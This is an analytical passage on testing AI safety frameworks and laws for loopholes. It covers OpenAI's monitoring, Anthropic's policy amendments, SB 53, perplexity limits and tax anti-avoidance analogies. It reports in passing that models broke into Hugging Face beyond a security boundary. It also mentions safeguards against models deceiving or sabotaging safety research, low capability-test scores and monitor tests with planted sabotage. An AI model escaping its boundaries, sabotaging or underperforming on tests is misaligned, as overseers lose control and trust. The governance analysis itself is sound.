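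The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that a model can do harm before release. KQED reports that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and the largest training runs, which it considered most dangerous, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools.

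OpenAI then extended the monitoring and paused some training for two weeks. Under the new arrangements, if an alert suggests that a model has broken out of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are "expected to pause the activity". The executive would ask what happens to an employee who doesn't pause it. Replacing "are expected to" with "must" would settle that, or the system could stop the run automatically unless somebody intervenes.

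The compliance officer would notice that stopping all work on a dangerous model also stops research into making it safer. In August, many uses of OpenAI's new Astra model were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. But if the framework exempted "safety research", the executive would soon find that many projects could be called that. The drafters could instead exempt named experiments that someone outside the product team has approved.

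### Clauses that let a company relax

The rival's release on Monday may be the executive's best argument. OpenAI has said that if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", it "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first have to do four things:

- confirm that the risks have really changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
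- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has met it. The executive could probably satisfy the third condition by arguing that criminals who can already use the rival's model gain little from a second one. If the last condition means that OpenAI's safeguards must be more protective than the rival's, it requires very little when the rival has none.

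Testing the clause on several companies in turn also shows that safeguards can fall sharply even when each company stays more protective than the one it cites. Suppose three companies have the same clause, and their safeguards score 10, 8 and 4 out of 10. The first cites the third and drops to 5. The second can now cite either of them and drop to 6. The combined score of the first two companies has then fallen by more than a third, from 18 to 11.

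There is still a case for such a clause. If one company holds back while a careless rival sells an equivalent model, the public gains little safety and customers move to the rival. Anthropic (2026) made a broader version of this argument when it rewrote its policy that February, reasoning that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their influence over how the technology develops.

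The rewrite changed what Anthropic promised. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. By contrast, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) opens with "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety" and has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

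It is more honest for a company to separate what it will do from what the whole industry should do than to make a promise it might not keep. But a reader who skims the document could mistake a recommendation for a promise. Testers can mark every sentence as a promise, a plan or a recommendation, then give the executive only the promises. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) needs the same treatment, because Google describes it as a set of protocols that "aims to address severe risks", and a company can fail to achieve an aim without breaking its word.

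### Amending the text before a release

If no clause in a framework allows a launch, an executive can try to change the framework beforehand. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote about its "ASL-3" security standard for protecting dangerous models from theft. The only insiders the standard had explicitly excluded from the threats it guards against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard.

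Anthropic called the revision minor, and it is extremely hard to stop a skilled employee who already has access. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic lowered the standard in order to meet it. An auditor could check by comparing the company's actual security on 13 May with both versions of the standard. The amendment made the release possible if that security met only the new version, but merely clarified the standard if it met both.

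Some revisions improve a policy. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. It argued that the extra days had produced better evaluations and that a tight schedule would lead to rushed ones. It also admitted that it couldn't measure a safety margin the policy called for, because the science wasn't good enough. If the policy couldn't be amended, it would have kept that requirement even though it was impossible to meet.

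Other revisions fix unclear wording that a trial application would probably have exposed. Version 3.0 set a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling the pace at which AI systems improve or doubling researchers' productivity. A model would probably reach the second threshold earlier, because more productive researchers still have to wait for computing power. Anthropic said 37 days after publication that it had meant the first. It could have found this ambiguity before publication by asking ten people whether an AI that doubled researchers' output would meet the threshold.

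The same update confirmed that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. Drafters should distinguish this flexibility from the kind the executive wants. A company can remain free to be more careful than its framework requires while limiting how easily it can relax the framework, for instance by publishing any relaxation 60 days before it takes effect.

### How SB 53 gave frameworks outside readers

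Until 2026, a company that misread its own framework mostly risked criticism. California's SB 53 changed that by requiring large AI developers to publish a framework and follow it. According to Fortune (2026), the law applies to large developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, and their frameworks must explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish any material change to their framework, with their reasons, within 30 days. The law bans misleading statements about compliance unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

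The 30 days allowed for publishing a change might help the executive, who could change the framework on Wednesday, launch on Thursday and publish the change next month. The attorney general could answer that a company must follow the published version. A drafter could settle the dispute by stating that no change takes effect until the company publishes it.

The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Even the smallest company that counts as a large developer, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in more than that in a day (about $1.37 million). Holmes's bad man would pay the fine rather than delay a launch by six weeks. He might worry more if each day without the required safeguards counted as a new violation.

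A framework can also become evidence under other laws. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while reassuring the public about its safeguards. The state wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits, which could cost it far more than $1 million. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

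### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) explains that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI was treating the model as high-risk, but the Midas Project saw no sign of these safeguards.

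OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has both high cyber capability and "long-range autonomy" (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have both. OpenAI had explained this interpretation in the safety report released with the model.

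OpenAI's reading makes some sense, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer opportunities to carry out a harmful plan. But others had read the framework differently well before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, treated cybersecurity as the one category that triggered safeguards against misalignment and didn't mention a second condition. Its author had no launch to attack or defend at the time, so it is better evidence of the natural reading than anything either side said in February.

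OpenAI's second condition is vague too. The company advertised GPT-5.3-Codex as able to "take on long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". A prosecutor would cite that sentence against the claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI could answer that a user can steer the model while it works, so the model doesn't necessarily complete long tasks independently. The framework needed a numerical threshold, such as how many hours a model can work without help on a specified set of tasks.

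OpenAI could have found the problem by giving ten employees the framework and a description of a model with high cyber capability but little autonomy, then asking them which safeguards the model needed. Publishing the clarification a month before the launch would also have helped, because even an honest explanation of an ambiguous clause looks like an excuse when the company gives it on the day it benefits.

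### Does legal force lead companies to promise less?

SB 53 requires each company to follow its own safety framework but lets the company decide most of what the framework says. A promise to do "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise to run twelve specific tests. The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint would have given any company's lawyers reason to suggest removing some details from its framework.

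It is harder to show that this has happened. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its old commitment to pause, but it attributed the change to competitors' behaviour, slow government action and the difficulty of measuring risk. The rewritten policy also introduced regular risk reports and published safety goals, which give outsiders more to check. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, yet in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. One expert told Fortune that this might help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

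A better test would compare all twelve companies' frameworks before and after the law took effect and count how many specific promises each company removed, added or softened from "will" to "may". Companies outside the law's scope could serve as a comparison group.

A company can also test its own draft for this effect. After the safety team writes the framework, a lawyer marks every sentence the company would rather not have to defend in court. Some will be careless promises the company could never keep. The rest are probably the most valuable sentences in the document, and the board should have to explain in writing why it is deleting any of them.

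### Stress-testing a limit on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that would apply across companies. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wanted to use perplexity as the shared measure. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week later OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards required before each increase.

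Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Researchers give the model a passage it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigned to each *token*, which is a word or part of a word. If the model gives each correct token a one-in-four chance, its perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity is better. *Pretraining loss* expresses the same result on a logarithmic scale. Pretraining is the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to predict text.

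Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the company's reply to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He describes Pachocki's idea as "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. A company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises them: loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, companies can shift the number by changing how they train or measure, and a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

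The report's figures make it easy to test a hypothetical rule that no company may train a model with a loss below 0.88. AECI is a score Anthropic uses for general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Allowed under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | Yes |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | No |

The rule would ban GPT-4.5 and allow o3, the most capable of the four, so it has a loophole and overreaches at the same threshold. Moving the threshold wouldn't correct the order in which the rule ranks the models. The rule has the same problem with Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

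A company could also raise its model's measured perplexity, without changing the model much, by dividing text into fewer tokens. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of 1 in 2⁶⁰. The first divides the passage into 20 tokens, so its perplexity is 2³, or 8. The second divides it into 30 tokens, so its perplexity is 2², or 4. A company trying to stay above a perplexity limit would choose the 20-token division. Measuring per character would prevent this, though the company might still choose a test passage that its model predicts badly.

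These objections are strongest against a limit based only on loss, which Pachocki didn't propose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agrees that perplexity leaves out at least half of what matters and is hard to compare between companies, but still considers it very useful. He notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit would have missed most of the progress in that time. The scores have improved sharply since GPT-5.3, and a limit might restrict companies more now. A METR researcher he quotes prefers perplexity to counting computation because it also reflects gains in efficiency. Pachocki also took a commercial risk by showing competitors where OpenAI stands.

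The other half of the proposed rule may be easier to exploit. Even if every company measured loss honestly, each could decide for itself that it had reached the monitoring milestone. The executive who wants to launch on Thursday would report the loss honestly and argue that the company now understands its models well enough. An agreed milestone would need a test that a company can fail, such as catching 95 of 100 sabotage attempts planted by an outside team.

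Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would catch o3 if crossing any one limit were enough to stop a company, though a faulty test could then halt a harmless model. If a company were stopped only after crossing every limit, the rule would repeat the mistake in the 2022 chip limits, which Nvidia got around by staying within just one of them.

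Capability tests also become less reliable when a low score lets a company continue. Even without cheating, the company could get a low score by putting little effort into getting the model's best performance. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, even though no shared limit gave it a reason to want low scores at the time. An outside evaluator could run the tests instead, but it would need permission to publish its scores and methods, which a company might want to redact.

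## Choosing repairs and deciding when a draft is ready

Testing produces a list of faults, and there is usually more than one way to fix each. Many repairs reduce loopholes but add overreach, or the reverse, so the drafters need a way to compare them.

### Comparing two wordings in numbers

Suppose the drafters try two wordings on 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 are harmful and 900 harmless:

| | Wording A | Wording B |
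|---|---|---|
| Harmful systems caught | 60 | 85 |
| Harmful systems missed | 40 | 15 |
| Harmless systems wrongly caught | 50 | 200 |

Let *c* be how many times worse it is to miss a harmful system than to catch a harmless one. Wording A then costs 40c + 50 and wording B costs 15c + 200. B is better when

> 40c + 50 > 15c + 200, which means c > 6

The value of *c* depends on how much people care about each kind of mistake, so no test can determine it. But legislators don't need to agree on an exact figure. If one thinks *c* is 10 and another thinks it is 50, both should vote for B.

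The figures in the table hold only if companies don't change their products. If a red team shows that 20 of the 60 harmful systems caught by A could escape through a cheap redesign, and that none could escape B, then the number A misses rises from 40 to 60. B is then better whenever *c* exceeds 3.3.

The drafters may also find a third wording that is better than both. Suppose they add an exemption to B that releases 120 of the harmless systems but also 5 harmful ones. This wording misses 20 harmful systems and wrongly catches 80 harmless ones. On the original figures, it is the best of the three for any *c* between 1.5 and 24, so people who disagreed about whether to choose A or B could probably accept it.

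### What each repair risks

| Repair | Fault it mainly reduces | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause | Both, if the purpose is specific | A vague purpose can support almost any reading |
| General anti-avoidance rule | Loopholes | Officials may use it against ordinary choices |
| Safe harbour | Overreach | Companies take the listed steps and do nothing more |
| Period to cure a breach | Overreach | Companies wait until someone catches them |
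| Intent requirement | Overreach | Careless companies escape |
| Limit on who may sue | Overreach | Nobody sues |
| Power to update numbers | Both | Officials may move a number too far |
| Worked examples in guidance | Both | Companies design products to match the examples |
| Expiry or review date | Both, but only later | A useful rule may lapse |

A *purpose clause* states what a rule is for. The chatbot clause could begin, "The purpose of this section is to prevent physical harm from a chatbot's advice about a particular person's health." A court could then see why the clause covers the insulin answers, whatever their label, and why it should not cover the ambulance message.

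Without such a clause, judges may refuse to add a purpose requirement. Tax Journal's *When Ramsay does not rescue HMRC* describes a British dispute over a simple statutory test for taxing partnerships. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, wanted to defeat an arrangement that met the test. Two tribunals declined to read a purpose requirement into it, and such arrangements became difficult only when a new section took effect in October 2024.

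An *intent requirement* protects people who break a rule by accident, but it can be hard to meet even against someone who planned carefully. Solicitors Journal's *HMRC v Burlington Loan Management* describes a company that bought a claim to £90.8 million of interest, which a tax treaty exempted from British tax. The treaty denied the exemption to anyone who acquired a claim mainly to "take advantage" of it. HMRC argued that the exemption must have been a main purpose of the purchase, because the purchase made no economic sense without it. The Court of Appeal rejected that reasoning.

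Requiring intent works even less well for some AI accidents. Nobody at OpenAI meant its models to break into Hugging Face, so a law that punished only intentional attacks would not have covered the incident. Drafters can instead use intent to set the size of the penalty, as Illinois does in its fingerprint law, which has higher penalties for intentional violations than for negligent ones.

### Britain's rule against abusive tax schemes

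Many countries have a *general anti-avoidance rule*, which lets officials undo a tax scheme even when it complies with every specific rule. Such a rule closes loopholes that nobody has found yet, but it could also let officials decide how much tax planning they will tolerate.

In December 2010 the British government asked the lawyer Graham Aaronson to study the idea. Aaronson opposed a broad rule because it would make HMRC "the arbiter of the limits of responsible tax planning", according to Tax Journal's *Anti-abuse rule will safeguard centre ground responsible tax planning, says Aaronson*. A year later he published a narrower draft aimed only at abuse.

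This kind of draft most needs to be tested on ordinary people. The tax adviser Simon McKie then did so in *The Acid Test* (2012), using invented taxpayers. One is a builder who earns £35,000 a year and cuts his yearly tax and national insurance from £8,643.95 to £5,095 by turning his business into a company. Another moves into his London flat for six months before selling it, so that he owes no tax on a £250,000 gain.

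Neither looks like an abusive scheme, yet McKie concluded that the draft might catch both. The draft protected any "reasonable exercise of choices" but did not say whose idea of reasonableness counted. McKie argued that HMRC would have a duty to collect whatever tax the law imposed, even from the builder, and that the builder, with only about £7,000 at stake, wouldn't pay advisers to fight it.

Parliament passed the rule in 2013. HMRC's *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020) explains how it works:

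1. HMRC asks whether a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of the arrangement. This is easy to show.
2. HMRC must then prove that the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". If a reasonable person could defend the arrangement, HMRC loses, even if other reasonable people would condemn it.
3. Before HMRC can finally apply the rule, it must get an opinion from an independent advisory panel. A court must consider the opinion but need not follow it.
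4. If the rule applies, HMRC makes a "just and reasonable" adjustment, which isn't necessarily the one that raises the most tax.

The guidance also says that choosing to trade through a company is "completely outside the target area". This settles the case of McKie's builder, although there is no evidence that his article prompted this statement.

The panel's first opinion, in 2017, concerned a scheme for paying people in gold. Tax Journal's *GAAR panel's first ruling* (2017) explains that the scheme relied on a difference between two subsections of an earlier anti-avoidance law, only one of which required that there be no connection with tax avoidance. The panel condemned the scheme, so the general rule helped close a loophole in a more specific law.

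By June 2022 the panel had published 19 opinions, at least 80% of them about contrived ways of paying employees or directors. HMRC had used these opinions to issue more than 3,700 notices, according to Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022). The panel published its first opinion in a taxpayer's favour that September, after 20 in HMRC's favour (Stein, 2022, *First GAAR Advisory Panel Decision in Taxpayer's Favour*).

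This record suggests that the rule has mostly caught the schemes it was meant to catch, but HMRC chose which cases to refer. Pinsent Masons' *HMRC will focus on mass market schemes*, written after the first opinion, predicted that HMRC would refer mass-marketed schemes and avoid risking a defeat over large corporate deals. Tax Research UK's *The new general anti-abuse rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) criticized the panel's membership, expecting tax professionals to tolerate more avoidance than the public would. HMRC's twenty straight wins don't support that prediction, though a lenient panel could still discourage HMRC from referring harder cases.

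The courts have hardly tested the anti-abuse rule. Tax Journal reports that HMRC first relied on a panel opinion before a tribunal in a case decided in 2023, and the tribunal rejected the scheme under ordinary tax law without ruling on the anti-abuse rule. Taxpayers have good reason not to appeal, because those who challenge the rule and lose can owe a penalty of 60% of the tax. The penalty discourages people from buying dubious schemes, but it also makes it risky to challenge HMRC when it applies the rule too aggressively.

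An AI law could borrow most of this design. If a company split its chatbot into three brands to stay below the law's user threshold, the regulator could ask a panel whether anyone could reasonably defend the split and, if not, count the brands' users together. A company with separate chatbots for children, adults and doctors would have a reasonable defence. The panel should include engineers and people who can speak for patients, not just the industry's lawyers.

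The comparison with tax law is imperfect because HMRC can usually collect unpaid tax years later, whereas a regulator can't undo the harm from a wrong insulin dose. So although a general rule is a useful backstop for an AI law, drafters should still close the loopholes they know about.

### Protecting honest companies

A *safe harbour* could let a chatbot company send an emergency message immediately if a doctor had approved the wording in advance. The company would no longer have a legal reason to withhold the advice to call an ambulance. But it might never improve the message, because a better version wouldn't be protected until a doctor approved it too.

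This kind of protection can narrow a rule considerably. HMRC promises in its guidance that benefiting from established international tax rules, including those for dividing a multinational's profits between countries, is not in itself abuse. It acknowledges that the anti-abuse rule therefore can't be applied to many of the cases that had caused public and parliamentary debate just before it passed.

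A *cure period* gives a company time to fix a breach before the regulator acts. Colorado's 60-day period is untested because the law's main duties haven't started yet, but the danger is predictable. If New York employers could buy an audit after the city caught them without one, they could skip the audit without risking a fine. Drafters can limit the cure period to a first breach, and to mistakes that a company can correct, such as a missing notice.

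Limiting who may sue would have helped California's election law, which let any recipient of a deepfake sue. But if only injured people can sue, a rule may go unenforced when they don't know they have been injured, like the applicants whom New York employers never told about their hiring software. An AI law could instead let a regulator bring cases on behalf of people unaware of the harm, but require a second body to review each unusual use of the regulator's powers, much as Britain's panel does for HMRC.

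### Numbers, examples and dates

Numbers in AI laws can quickly become outdated. SB 53 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026, about a year after it became law, Anthropic disclosed in the same article as Kaplan's loss figures that most of the Claude models it had released that year were below the threshold, including some that had advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum discussion of the disclosure, the count includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get under the threshold by leaving out a stage of training.

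A regulator with the power to change the computation threshold could respond faster than a legislature. To limit overreach, the law could set a range for the threshold, require the regulator to publish its reasons, and give companies notice before a lower figure takes effect. The law could also let the regulator add a second measure besides computation.

Worked examples help people who can't afford a lawyer to interpret a broad rule. Courts must take account of the examples in HMRC's guidance that the panel has approved. HMRC dates each edition, so taxpayers can find the one that applied when they acted. But *Examining HMRC's GAAR guidance* (Phillips and Stewart, 2013) points out that people whose affairs don't match an example exactly still can't be sure where they stand. Others may work around the examples, as some of the companies McBarnet studied did. It helps to publish examples in pairs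 that differ in one fact, and to explain why that fact changes the answer.

A *review date* forces the legislature to look at a rule again. Illinois took 16 years to change the damages in its fingerprint law, and a review after three years might have raised the problem sooner. An *expiry date* puts more pressure on legislators because the rule ends unless they renew it. But it also gives companies a reason to delay compliance as the date approaches, and a deadlocked legislature could lose a good law. Expiry therefore suits an experimental clause or a temporary concession, such as Colorado's cure period, better than a basic safety duty.

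### Estimating how many faults remain

Drafters could always run another test, so they need a way to decide when to stop. For this, software engineers have borrowed a method that biologists use to count animals. The method isn't established in lawmaking, but drafters can easily try it.

Two teams search the same draft without talking to each other. Suppose the first finds 12 faults and the second finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 10 faults are half of the total:

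> estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, which leaves about 4 unfound.

Small changes in the overlap can change the estimate a lot. If the teams had shared only 4 faults, the estimate would be 30 in total, with 12 unfound. A version of the formula by the statistician Douglas Chapman corrects for small samples and gives a total of about 19 in the original example, but the rough 95% range for unfound faults still runs from zero to about nine.

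The estimate is usually too low because some faults are much easier to find than others, and both teams tend to find the easy ones, which makes their lists overlap more. Suppose a draft has 10 obvious faults, each of which a team has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 subtle ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, each team finds 11 faults, and 8.3 of them are on both lists. The formula puts the total at about 15, which implies that only about one fault remains unfound, when about 16 of the 30 do.

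Teams with the same training or checklist will also find too many of the same faults, which makes the formula underestimate the total. If one team looks only at definitions and the other only at penalties, they will find few of the same faults and the formula will overestimate the total.

Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested capture-recapture formulas on documents whose faults they already knew. Professionals at a NASA centre had inspected eight versions of software requirements, each with 15 to 29 faults. The formulas generally underestimated the number of faults, and none was accurate enough to rely on with fewer than four inspectors. A drafter with eight reviewers may therefore learn more if they search alone than if they form two teams, at least in the first round.

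A poor estimate of the number of faults can still lead to a good decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, give the example of an organisation that wants inspectors to find at least 57% of the faults in a document. If the inspectors find 20 of 30 faults, they have found 67%. Estimating the total at 24 would wrongly suggest that they had found 83%, but the document passes either way. In simulations of two-person inspections, Chapman's formula led to better decisions than the then-common practice of never inspecting a document twice.

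Drafters should trust the method more as a reason to continue testing than as a reason to stop. If two similar teams find few of the same faults, many others probably remain. But the teams may find nearly all the same faults because they have the same blind spots.

AI searches make the problem worse. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) explains that the method fails for programs that search software automatically, because it's often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw and because the searches aren't independent. Two runs of one AI model on a draft law would probably have both problems, since the model may describe the same loophole in many ways and miss the same loopholes each time.

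Another check is to plant faults in a copy of the draft and count how many the testers find. If they miss four planted loopholes out of ten, they have probably missed real ones too. Briand and colleagues note the main objection, which is that planted faults tend to be easier to find than real ones, so even a perfect score is weak evidence that the testers found all the real faults.

The number of remaining faults also doesn't measure how much damage they would do. One undiscovered loophole that every large company could use would matter more than a dozen obscure ones. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) argues that the decision to release software should depend on how likely users are to encounter a defect. The risk is greater for a law because companies deliberately look for loopholes and tell their clients about them.

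A sensible stopping rule combines several kinds of evidence. Before testing starts, the drafters might decide to continue until a new team finds no serious fault and the earlier teams have found at least 80% of the estimated total. They should count only tests of the repaired text, because a narrow repair may still allow the original trick in another form. If a deadline comes first, the drafters should tell whoever adopts the draft which conditions it failed.

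### A record that outsiders can check

A short public record would let outsiders judge whether the drafters did this work. The invented example below is for the chatbot clause:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text tested | Draft 3, with repairs tested again in draft 4 |
| Testers | Nine trial readers and two red teams, with their employers named |
| Cases tried | 40 cases. Readers disagreed on 11 under draft 3 and on 3 under draft 4 |
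| Attacks found | 16 different faults. The teams found 12 and 10, with 6 in common |
| Repairs made | 13, including a new rule that adds up users across affiliated companies |
| Risks accepted | 3, including a delay for unusual emergencies that the approved script doesn't cover |
| Accepted by | The minister, with written reasons for each risk |
| Still unknown | About 4 unfound faults, probably an underestimate |
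| Next test | After 12 months, or sooner if a much stronger AI model becomes available |

The list of accepted risks should name the person who accepted them, because drafters can't decide on their own how much harm the public should tolerate. If a company drafts a safety framework, that person should be a board member, not the executive who wants to launch.

Outsiders can check such a record by giving the 40 cases to new readers or attacking one of the repairs. They should be suspicious if the drafters report no disagreements and no accepted risks, since real tests nearly always produce some. If the drafters need to withhold the details of a loophole they couldn't close, they can still publish how serious it is and show the full entry to a legislative committee or an outside auditor.

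*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) comes close to this. It proposes that AI companies log all their computing and publish how much of it goes into making AI more capable. One supplement, "Attacks & Loopholes", argues that the proposal's own basic method wouldn't withstand companies with a strong reason to cheat. Another proposes extra auditing and estimates that this could limit the error to about 6%. That estimate is Dean and Larsen's own, but a critic can see which attacks they considered and look for one they missed.
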